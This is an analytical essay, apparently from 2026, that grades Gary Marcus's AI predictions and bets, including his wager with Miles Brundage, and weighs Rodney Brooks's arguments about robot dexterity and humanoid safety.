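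The prediction about US regulation was a little riskier, because Congress could have acted. Instead, it mainly argued over whether to stop the states from regulating AI. According to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025), the Senate removed such a ban from a large bill in July, and another attempt failed in December. Marcus was right that Americans would still have little protection. He also predicted that much of the world would increasingly look to Europe for guidance, which nobody can really grade. Power use rose, and the safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models, still had no authority to stop a company from releasing one.

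Marcus predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and probably less than 5%. In the United States alone, 10% is about 17 million people. A reader commented that even 5 to 10% would be "massive in just one year". *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that workers were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. But workers can use AI for some tasks without losing their jobs to it, and Todd found no large effect on employment by October 2026.

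Two predictions in this group are harder to grade, and either could be the one Marcus counted as wrong. He expected OpenAI to keep previewing products months or years before they were solid and widely available at an accessible price. That fits o3, which OpenAI previewed in December 2024 and released in April 2025, but free users got GPT-5 at launch. He also expected driverless cars to stay in a modest number of cities, "mainly in the West". In the United States the number was modest, with Waymo serving five metropolitan areas at the end of the year. But Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in China that October, so "mainly in the West" looks doubtful if he meant Western countries.

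### Musk, Hinton and the value of a wrong opponent

Marcus was plainly right about AGI. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review of other people's forecasts, graded a related prediction by Musk "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to evaluate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Musk's forecast as a miss. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Musk's new prediction that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

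How much credit Marcus deserves depends on how many informed people agreed with Musk. Taylor found that most of the evaluated predictions about 2025 overestimated AI's progress, but warned that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive soon. Being more accurate than these forecasters doesn't show that Marcus was more accurate than informed people in general.

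The radiologist prediction deserves even less credit. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger cites figures showing that the US had 30,723 radiologists in 2014 and 36,024 in 2023, an increase of 17.3%. These figures don't cover 2025, but they make it very unlikely that AI replaced many radiologists that year. Hinton's deadline had also passed in 2021, so by January 2025 Marcus was contradicting a forecast that was already plainly wrong.

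The prediction about the Marcus-Brundage tasks has a clearer threshold. Taylor, an outsider, graded it correct because AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but not four of the ten.

### "Haunt", "modest" and "far from reliable"

Marcus predicted that hallucinations would "continue to haunt generative AI". They did, at rates that varied by model and test. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported that the model hallucinated on 33% of questions in a test about public figures, about twice the rate of the earlier o1. In August it reported that GPT-5 with extended reasoning made a major factual error in about 5% of its answers to typical ChatGPT questions, compared with 22% for o3.

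Marcus's prediction is correct on any of these figures. It would also have been correct at 1%, since a lawyer who files an invented court case is in trouble however rarely it happens. If he had predicted that every leading model would still make major errors in at least 10% of its answers on OpenAI's test, he would have been wrong. His predictions that unreliability and "reasoning flubs" would haunt AI are also correct, but even a large improvement during the year couldn't have made any of the three wrong.

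Marcus's prediction of "modest or nonexistent" profits can at least be compared with company accounts. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, but it lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026). Their net losses were much larger, but accounting charges inflated them. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) put OpenAI's at about $38.5 billion. Anthropic's was $42 billion, including a $34 billion accounting charge, according to Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026).

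This prediction is a clear hit because Marcus specified "profits from AI models", even though some companies that build them made a lot of money. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* gives 2025 operating profits of $129 billion for Alphabet and $83 billion for Meta, but both companies earn most of their money from advertising. Demand for AI was strong despite the missing profits, and Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year.

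Marcus predicted that AI agents would be "endlessly hyped" but "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". Newport concludes in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that agents fell well short of their promise outside programming. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. The best agent of 2025 scored 72.6% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Few employers would call an assistant reliable if it failed more than a quarter of such tasks, though that score would have seemed remarkable two years earlier.

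Programming fits the prediction about agents poorly. When Marcus published his list, Anthropic's best model solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. By November 2025, its best model solved 81%. Software development is one of the largest white-collar professions, so it is hardly a "very narrow" use. Marcus still seems right overall, because an agent that fails on one problem in five needs a person to check its work. But agents improved most that year in programming, the field where they mattered most, and the only entry that pointed toward this was one of his two low-confidence predictions.

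The last high-confidence entry should hardly count. In it, Marcus stood by three predictions he had made an hour before OpenAI demonstrated o3 on 20 December 2024. He reported the next day, in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*, that people were amazed and the public didn't get to try the model, as he had predicted. So two of the three had come true before the list appeared, much as academics were already complaining about deep learning when Brooks predicted that they would. The third, that o3 would be reliable on some kinds of problems and not others, would be true of nearly any software.

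Marcus's count of 16 out of 17 is therefore fair, and perhaps slightly strict. Every high-confidence prediction held up, apart from the two doubtful ones about product previews and driverless cars. By contrast, even a sympathetic regrading of the 2024 list lowers his score by nearly a third.

### The predictions he didn't count

Marcus was less sure of the other eight predictions, which are more interesting because several could easily have failed. Three use "could" or "may well", so strictly they can't be proved wrong. The grades below treat these three as plain statements.

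| Prediction for 2025 | Confidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting technical advantage for any company; China and some European systems catch up | Medium | Half right |
| Few companies and fewer consumers adopt o3 at wide scale | Medium | Probably right |
| Companies' use of AI in production stays tentative | Medium | Can't be graded |
| Valuations of major AI companies start to fall | Medium | Wrong |
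| OpenAI's video generator Sora still has trouble with physics | Medium | Right |
| Neurosymbolic AI becomes much more prominent | Medium | Can't be graded |
| A large cyberattack in which generative AI plays an important part | Low | Half right |
| No "GPT-5 level" model | Low | Right |

The clear miss is about valuations. Investors valued OpenAI at a little over $150 billion when Marcus wrote the list and at $500 billion in a share sale in October 2025. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵, 2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, gives a figure of $730 billion for early 2026. Marcus had just admitted to misjudging investors in 2024, and he then made much the same mistake. This time he hedged, quoting the old warning that markets can stay irrational longer than a doubter can stay solvent.

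Marcus's prediction about technical advantages was right about China. Taylor notes that DeepSeek's V3.2, released in the last quarter of 2025, scored about as well as o3. No European model had clearly caught up by then, so Marcus gets half credit.

Marcus thought o3's price would put people off. After the demonstration he cited an estimate that a single call might cost $1,000. OpenAI then released the model at a far lower price and cut the price by another 80% in June. Usage still seems to have been low. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that before GPT-5 only 7% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers had used any reasoning model on a given day. Marcus was probably right that consumers wouldn't use o3 much, but price may not have been the reason, since those subscribers paid a flat monthly fee.

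The prediction about production use has the same problem as "modest lasting corporate adoption" in 2024. Marcus didn't say how much use would no longer count as "tentative". Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so its twelvefold revenue growth is evidence against the prediction, but plenty of companies were still only running trials.

In December 2025 Marcus wrote only that neurosymbolic AI, the mix of neural networks and explicit rules that he favors, was "starting to rise", which is weaker than the prediction's "much more prominent". The grade also depends on what counts as neurosymbolic. In July he had argued that models such as o3 are partly neurosymbolic because they write and run code while answering. If he's right, hundreds of millions of people were using neurosymbolic AI by the end of the year, and the prediction clearly came true. But most people in the industry would call these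 systems LLMs with tools. Without a definition of neurosymbolic AI or a measure of prominence, the prediction is best left ungraded.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations. It estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work. That is certainly what Marcus called an "important causal role". The attack was less clearly "large-scale", because the hackers got into only a few of their targets. Brundage had warned that 2025 might bring AI capable of causing an incident with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, but Taylor found no strong sign that such AI had arrived.

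Marcus handled GPT-5 better than in 2024, when his prediction depended partly on a product name. This time he defined a GPT-5-level model as a huge leap in all areas, "as judged by community consensus". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the consensus was that it fell short. *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes Altman's admission that OpenAI "totally screwed up" the release, and presents the reaction as vindicating Marcus. Altman was referring to the launch, not the model's abilities, but the disappointment was widespread.

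Marcus also suggested, in his low-confidence group, that models would instead become very good at tasks for which developers can generate high-quality training data. This may be the most perceptive prediction on the list. It describes 2025 well in both programming and mathematics. Todd gives a top score of 40% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

Marcus gets 4 points, or 67%, on the six predictions here that can be graded. Adding them to his own count for the high-confidence group lowers his hit rate from 94% to 87%. Six predictions are too few to test whether his confidence labels mean much, but he did score lower on these than on the high-confidence group, and the one clear miss was a prediction he had been less sure of.

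### How many hits should anyone expect?

Suppose each of the 17 high-confidence claims had a 95% chance of being true when Marcus published it. A forecaster with no special insight, who simply agreed with all 17, would expect 17 × 0.95 = 16.15 hits. That is almost exactly what Marcus reported. The result would be much more impressive if the claims had been less likely:

| Chance of each claim in January 2025 | Expected hits out of 17 | Chance of 16 or more hits |
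|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16.2 | 79% |
| 90% | 15.3 | 48% |
| 80% | 13.6 | 12% |
| 60% | 10.2 | 0.2% |

The last column assumes that the claims are independent, but a model that stopped hallucinating would also be more reliable and a better agent. This correlation makes very high and very low totals more likely but doesn't change the expected number of hits.

A Brier score has the same limitation. If "high confidence" means 95%, one miss in 17 gives a score of 0.055, and if it means 80%, the score is 0.075. Both are far better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything, but anyone could score that well by choosing nearly certain claims. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), which grades the forecasts in an annual industry review, argues that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". Its own hit rate was 53% on 59 predictions, most of which were about unlikely events.

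Marcus could reply that prominent people were predicting the opposite. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, expected ChatGPT to start filling out paperwork and booking hotels. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, announced a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. In March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor graded that prediction false "in the relevant sense". By December, according to Transformer, "imminent AGI" was out of fashion, which makes Marcus's claims look safer now than they did in January.

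This is a good reply for some of the claims, especially the one about agents. It does little to support the total score, because most of the 17 claims, such as the one about copyright lawsuits, didn't contradict anything these executives were saying. If the claims about AGI, agents and the Marcus-Brundage tasks each had only a 50% chance of being right, and the other 14 each had a 97% chance, the expected number of hits would still be about 15. Someone who got all three contested claims wrong and everything else right would score 14 out of 17, or 82%, which also sounds excellent. So Marcus's hit rate is very little evidence of whether he was right where people disagreed with him. He was right about all three contested claims, which is better evidence of his judgment than the 16 out of 17.

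His list also says little about how fast AI would improve. Only two entries contain a numerical threshold, for the tasks and for jobs, and neither came close to failing. In the same post, he directed readers to a survey by AI Digest that asked for exact forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue. Epoch AI found that the median answers were close on most of the benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Todd argues that most forecasters, including those with the best records, underestimated AI's progress from early 2025 to late 2026, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He estimates that events the leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. If so, Marcus was right to reject the executives' deadlines for 2025, but on a list that covers a single year, he would get the same credit whether those deadlines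 were six months or decades too early.

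## 2022 to 2027: Marcus's bets and predictions with later deadlines

Marcus has also made predictions with later deadlines, and he has offered or pledged money on several of them. Most are about whether AI will be able to do a specific task, such as following a film or cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Much of Marcus's earlier criticism had relied on short prompts that a model got wrong, and those went out of date quickly. In *My Bet*, a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave an advanced version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed when Marcus tried them in January 2020. It got between five and seven right. Alexander expected later models to answer Marcus's newer examples correctly too, though he stressed that this wouldn't prove Marcus wrong about whether such models are truly intelligent. Predicting that AI won't manage a whole task by a given year is bolder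 than showing a failed prompt, because a better model can refute the prediction.

### The 2022 challenge to Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022, Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. The next day Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong. Marcus defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who coined the term in its current usage, said he was happy with that. Since a definition alone can't settle a bet, Marcus added five predictions. In 2029, he wrote, AI will not be able to:

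- watch a movie and accurately explain what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motivations;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert;
- convert arbitrary written proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

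Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three. This makes the bet harder for Musk to win, but it fits the word "general", and Marcus labeled and dated the change.

Within a week, others had matched Marcus's stake and brought the total to $500,000. The first was the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa. Marcus (2022) and Wadhwa wrote in Fortune that Musk had "misled the public about how far we still have to go", and Musk never replied.

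Musk didn't reply to later offers either. In April 2024, after Musk predicted AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, Marcus offered to bet $1 million that he was wrong. Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh had then offered to raise the stake to $10 million. In 2026 Marcus offered to bet another $1 million against Musk's newest forecast. Musk's silence in 2024 is weak evidence that he doubted his forecast. Marcus explained that he and Hankejh could win by finding just one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI couldn't, and he admitted that he wouldn't take the bet in Musk's place either.

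Marcus may be lucky that Musk ignored the 2022 terms, which were much less favorable to him. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed related forecasts that gave AI a 96% chance of achieving more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030, with 99% for the novel and 90% for the proofs. If those forecasts are right, a film, a novel and a set of proofs would be enough to beat him, even if AI still couldn't cook or write bug-free programs.

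Another prediction in the letter has already come true. Marcus "absolutely" guaranteed that Tesla would not ship level 5 cars in 2022 or 2023. Level 5 cars can drive themselves anywhere in any conditions. Since 2015, Musk had been promising self-driving cars within about two years, so this was an easy prediction.

### The terms of the bet with Miles Brundage

At the end of 2024 Marcus found someone willing to bet with him, Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October after six years and was optimistic about how fast AI would improve. Their bet, set out on 30 December in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, covers ten tasks. If AI systems can perform at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

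These stakes imply a minimum level of confidence for each man. If p is the chance that Brundage wins, he breaks even when

p × $2,000 = (1 − p) × $20,000

which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. Marcus needs only a 9% chance of winning. Someone who thought Brundage was 85% likely to win should still have been glad to take Marcus's side, so accepting the bet tells readers almost nothing about what Marcus believes. The two men pointed this out themselves in an update.

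They also promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the result determines only who chooses the charities. The bet is therefore a weaker financial test than the stakes suggest, although Brundage could lose control of ten times as much money as Marcus.

Forecasters thought Brundage had offered far too much. In the same January 2025 snapshot, Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. He was a strong favorite in this bet but a long shot in the 2022 challenge, though several of the tasks are the same. The pass mark explains most of the difference, since Musk needed three tasks out of five and Brundage needs eight out of ten. Three of the ten are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and Brundage needs at least one of these even if AI can do the other seven. A commenter on the original post thought these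 three were closer to superintelligence than to AGI and told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal.

Suppose AI had a 40% chance of managing each of the three prize-level tasks and a 90% chance of managing each of the other seven. If the tasks were independent, Brundage would win about 51% of the time, far short of the 91% he needs. They aren't really independent, but he would still need to be extremely confident about nearly every task.

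A panel that both men accept will decide the bet, which is a clear improvement on self-grading. The panel can consult experts and take months if necessary. The tasks must not require ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring is fine. The judges are to decide whether a task is feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. This is fair to Brundage, because companies have little reason to build an obituary writer. But the judges may have to estimate what a team could build, which leaves more room for disagreement than checking a finished system.

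### The ten tasks in December 2026

Marcus wrote in December 2025 that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". On 2 September 2026 Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero". Neither he nor Brundage appears to have conceded anything, and the bet still has more than a year to run. The verdicts below are estimates of what a reasonable panel would find if it met today:

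| Task | Likely verdict today | What the judges would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Disputed | How many mistakes an ordinary viewer may make |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Probably met | How reliable an ordinary reader is |
| Write brief biographies and obituaries up to New York Times standard | Probably feasible | Which hallucinations are "obvious" |
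| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Probably not met | How many games to test, and how much help to allow |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Probably feasible | How many briefs in a row must be clean |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Disputed | Whether to allow the bugs that experts leave |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and nonfiction | No agreed test | Who judges, and whether they know that AI wrote it |
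| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No agreed test | The same |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Disputed | Whether mathematics counts, and how much human guidance to allow |
| Convert arbitrary written proofs into machine-checkable form | Probably met, but needs a test | Which papers to use |

Several of these verdicts depend on whether the judges compare AI with people or require it to make no mistakes. Marcus and Brundage described the first four tasks as things ordinary adults can do. But ordinary adults misremember plots and miss jokes, and most moviegoers would fail if inventing one minor detail were enough to fail. A fair test would therefore give some people the same film and the same questions.

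The code task has the same difficulty to a greater degree. The two men classed it as expert-level work, but human experts rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug. Length is no longer the main obstacle for AI agents, so the outcome depends on how the judges interpret "reliably" and "bug-free". In 2022 Marcus suggested that mathematical verification of programs might help. Verification proves that a program meets its formal specification, but someone must still check that the specification matches what a non-expert customer wanted.

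The strict standard makes sense for legal briefs, but it is hard to meet. If a system invents 1% of its citations and each brief contains 30, about 26% of its briefs will include at least one fake. A builder could stay within the budget and still connect the system to a database of real cases and reject any citation that isn't in it. This is ordinary engineering, so the task looks feasible even for a model that sometimes hallucinates.

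The video game task is harder than it may sound. At the start of 2026, AI systems probably still couldn't play a game like *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old without special help. Even success at *Pokémon* wouldn't be enough, because the bet calls for new games and original puzzles, and the models' training data contains plenty of advice about *Pokémon*.

### Machine-checked proofs

The proof task has the clearest test. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns that the original wording, "arbitrary" proofs, could include ones that rely on large areas of mathematics nobody has yet translated for a computer. After he discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, Marcus and Brundage clarified that AI must convert 20 papers from different areas and get all 20 right. The papers may rely only on results already in libraries of formal mathematics, or on a limited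 number of extra pages, with the limit listed as "TBA".

Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a market on the 2022 version of this task, but its test requires AI to convert at least 75% of the proofs in the mathematics preprints posted in 2029. In May 2026 traders gave this an 83% chance. A system that converted exactly 75% of papers would have about a 0.3% chance of getting the 20 out of 20 that the bet requires, and it would need to convert nearly 97% to have an even chance. However, the bet's papers should be easier than average because their background is already in a library, so a system could pass either test and fail the other.

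The year's mathematical results are strong evidence that AI can do this. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which relied on the proof checker Lean, is 250,000 pages long, according to Marcus. A system that can help produce a formal argument of that length should be able to handle many ordinary papers. However, someone who writes a new proof can choose steps that suit the library, while someone who converts an old one must follow the author's steps and fill in whatever the author thought too obvious to explain. A person must also check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, because Lean checks only the proof.

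The other gap in the evidence is the failure rate. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics articles on 6 October, after its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result. The next day Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had revealed neither its procedure nor how often the system failed. He was right to ask, because 722 successes could come from 800 attempts or from 80,000, and the failure rate matters a great deal in a test that demands 20 successes out of 20. Still, anyone can choose 20 papers and run the test without OpenAI's cooperation, and a good current system would probably pass or come close.

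### Does a mathematical proof count as a Nobel-caliber discovery?

If AI manages all seven of the more ordinary tasks, the discovery task could decide the bet. It requires a Nobel-caliber, paradigm-shifting discovery made with "little or no human involvement". The Riemann proof is easily of Nobel caliber, but Alpöge guided the work for months, so it fails the condition on human involvement. Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques or concepts, which counts against calling it a paradigm shift.

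OpenAI's October results seem to have needed less human help, judging by the three-hour average, though the company's vague account makes this hard to confirm. Marcus thought the new system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or might only be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no value outside mathematics. The second possibility matters less for the discovery task than he implies, because the bet requires discoveries but doesn't require the method behind them to work in other fields.

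Mathematicians have their own reservations. In July Alpöge and Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed by another such map. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that people could check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Benjamin Friedman, who wrote the Proofs and Prompts article, believes results verified in Lean but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He says he doesn't *know* a result is true until he has studied it himself. A correct answer that nobody understands can end a famous problem without changing how anyone works, so these objections are relevant to whether the answer is "paradigm-shifting", but not to whether it is a discovery.

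There is also no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The judges could treat "Nobel-caliber" as a measure of importance, which seems sensible, or decide that "scientific discoveries" excludes pure mathematics. If they included mathematics, they could reasonably find a 2026 result that qualifies. Strict judges could find none, and they might want to wait years to see whether a result had changed its field.

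Even a much simpler test can be awkward to apply. Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer the forecaster thought the prediction was clearly wrong, but then looked more closely and found the case "a bit more ambiguous". In August 2026, Litt conceded his own bet about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

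Marcus is still the favorite to beat Brundage, because Brundage needs the judges to decide nearly every disputed task in his favor. But Marcus's "approximately zero" was probably too low even in September, and it looks worse after the autumn's mathematical results. If Marcus wins with a final count of six or seven, he will still have badly underestimated how far AI had come 16 months before the deadline.

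### The list for 2029

A separate market tracks nine predictions for 2029 attributed to Marcus. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* showed these prices in March 2026:

| Prediction for 2029 | Traders' estimate |
|---|---|
| China and the US are basically tied in LLMs | 22% |
| Pure LLMs still hallucinate | 67% |
| Pure LLMs still make stupid errors | 50% |
| LLM profit margins are slim | 50% |
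| Human experts still far outclass AI in plenty of jobs | 76% |
| Some occupations that existed in 2025 are gone | 90% |
| Driverless taxis are common, but in under half of the world's cities of 100,000 or more | 59% |
| Specialized models still beat general chatbots in many domains | 87% |
| Humanoid home robots over five feet tall are still demos | 32% |

These estimates add up to 5.3 expected hits out of nine, a much lower rate than Marcus gave himself for 2024 or 2025. They deserve little weight, however, because the market had attracted only about 600 units of play money and some of its estimates are odd. Driverless taxis are very unlikely to reach half of the thousands of cities with more than 100,000 people by 2029, so 59% looks too low unless traders doubted that the rides would be "common".

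The market's creator called Marcus's own resolutions for 2024 "somewhat debatable" and planned to use "general consensus" instead. Because that isn't well defined either, the creator promised not to bet. Another user commented that he had written more precise criteria for Marcus's 2026 list. The creator replied that precise criteria don't necessarily lead to the right answer. The creator also rejected the other obvious graders, arguing that people shouldn't score their own predictions, an LLM shouldn't judge whether LLMs make errors, and traders who vote in a poll have a stake in the result.

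Consensus may work for humanoid robots, but it will be harder to reach on what counts as a "pure" LLM. Marcus allows that "alternative architectures may do better" on hallucinations and stupid errors, and he has argued that models that write and run code are already partly neurosymbolic. By that standard, a chatbot that looks up its facts or checks its proofs in Lean is not a pure LLM. If every leading product works that way in 2029, AI could be highly reliable and both predictions would still be correct, because they cover only pure LLMs, which hardly anyone would be using.

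## 2018 to 2026: predictions on robot hands, home robots and humanoids

Marcus's prediction that tall home humanoids will still be demos in 2029 concerns a field in which Brooks has worked for decades. Apart from the conversational agent, Brooks's 2018 list has seven entries on what robots, or machines more generally, will be able to do:

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's comment in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
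| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Widely used robot hands hadn't improved in 40 years |
| A robot can get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture | NET 2026 for a lab demo, NET 2030 for an expensive product, NET 2035 for an affordable one | Robots still struggle with things that people do easily |
| A robot can physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet | NET 2028 | Robots that help with only one task may come sooner |
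| A robot can carry a package the last ten yards, from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | None |
| An AI system has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Explaining this would take a whole new post |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Much harder than most people imagine |
| A robot has a real idea of its own existence, or understands people as a six-year-old does | NIML | None |

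None of these entries mentions humanoid robots. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that he had been predicting abilities, not particular technologies, so by his account a robot of any shape could prove him wrong.

Investors have since put billions of dollars into humanoids, but Brooks has called the all-purpose assistants Musk imagines "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He doesn't object to the human shape itself. He began building humanoids at MIT in 1992, and Rethink Robotics sold thousands of robots with human-like upper bodies. But he now sells a competing product, Robust.AI's wheeled robots. When he was raising money for them, some investors asked why anyone would build them if humanoids were going to take over most human jobs within two years.

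### Why Brooks thinks video is the wrong data

Brooks begins his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* by arguing that a humanoid makes more sense than a different machine for each job only if it can take over a person's work without anyone reorganizing that work. He says this requires hands about as good as a person's.

Robots have long been bad at handling objects. In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, got a computer-controlled hand to stack blocks. Robots still mostly use suction cups or a mid-1960s gripper design with two parallel fingers that open and close. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

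Humanoid companies hope that machine learning will succeed where this engineering failed. Neural networks have learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from huge numbers of examples. Tesla and the California humanoid company Figure therefore planned to train robots on video of people doing ordinary tasks. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a robot that learned to walk through cluttered homes from human video, without any robot demonstrations.

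Brooks replies that the earlier successes depended on engineers choosing the right input. Speech systems usually split sound into frequency bands, using methods from telephone research on what a listener needs to hear. Image networks have a structure modeled on the animal visual cortex, and LLMs receive text already cut into tokens. People had long known how to record speech, images and text and send them to someone elsewhere who could understand them. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record and replay touch.

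He then argues that dexterity depends on touch. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she drops matches and takes about four times as long, although she can still see and can feel the forces in her muscles. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

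Video records little of this. A person may lift a full milk carton and an empty one with nearly the same movement but very different forces. Video is even less useful when the hand is out of sight, as when someone feels for keys at the bottom of a bag. Brooks therefore considers video the wrong kind of data, however much is collected.

He also thinks companies are trying to learn the wrong thing. They train a policy, a rule that turns current sensor readings into the robot's next action. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. In January 2026 he was confident that both criticisms would hold for at least ten years, but less sure of his broader suspicion that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

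The match video is good evidence that people rely on touch, but it doesn't show that robots must. The woman had used her fingertips all her life and had no time to adapt when she lost feeling in them. One reader pointed to a law clerk who was born without a sense of touch and lives independently. Brooks answered that the clerk's dexterity is very different from other people's and that she couldn't do many factory jobs. That is a fair reply to anyone promising a robot that can do every manual job, but a robot with her abilities would still be extremely useful.

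The success of language models is an awkward precedent for Brooks. Another reader noted that skeptics had long expected machines to need experience of the world to master language, because words refer to things outside the text. Brooks says in the essay that everyone had expected this, and that the success of LLMs surprised him too. Training on video could produce a similar surprise in dexterity, although video doesn't contain the forces a hand has to apply, while text does contain the words a model has to produce.

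### Why a larger robot is more dangerous when it falls

The essay also argues that the way humanoids walk may make them dangerous to people nearby. People have springy tendons that store energy from one step for the next. Most walking humanoids are stiff and keep their balance by using powerful motors to make fast corrections. If a correction fails and the robot falls, its metal legs may be moving fast enough to injure anyone they hit.

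Small humanoids feel fairly safe to stand beside, but Brooks warns that this doesn't carry over to large ones. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its volume and mass by 2³ = 8, and Brooks concludes that the energy behind an injury also rises eightfold. This is an underestimate for a simple fall, which releases energy equal to mass × gravity × height. The height also doubles, so the energy is 8 × 2 = 16 times as much.

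Companies can avoid some of this by building tall robots from lighter parts, and Brooks says many now do. He objects that light robots can't carry much or hold up an elderly person, which is one of the main reasons to want a humanoid at home. He advises people to stay at least 3 meters from a full-size robot while it walks.

A commenter who seems to work for Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, replied that control software can now imitate springs. The commenter also noted that industrial robots commonly work behind barriers, and called 24 months a "conservative timeline" for a robot safe enough to work outside them. That deadline falls in late 2027. Brooks, who had once been too close to a Digit when it fell, told the commenter not to expect one that soon.

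### The case for learning from demonstration

Companies that train robots by demonstration disagree with Brooks about what limits robots. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argues that the biggest challenge is generalization, or doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. The company's robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. If that is the main obstacle, varied training examples matter more than better fingertips.

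Figure has also moved some way toward Brooks's position. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents a later model that takes input from touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms and head. This weakens his complaint that the company relies on vision alone, but also suggests that he was right about what was missing. A few sensors are still far fewer than 1,000 receptors per fingertip, and human video can't teach a robot what the sensors' readings mean.

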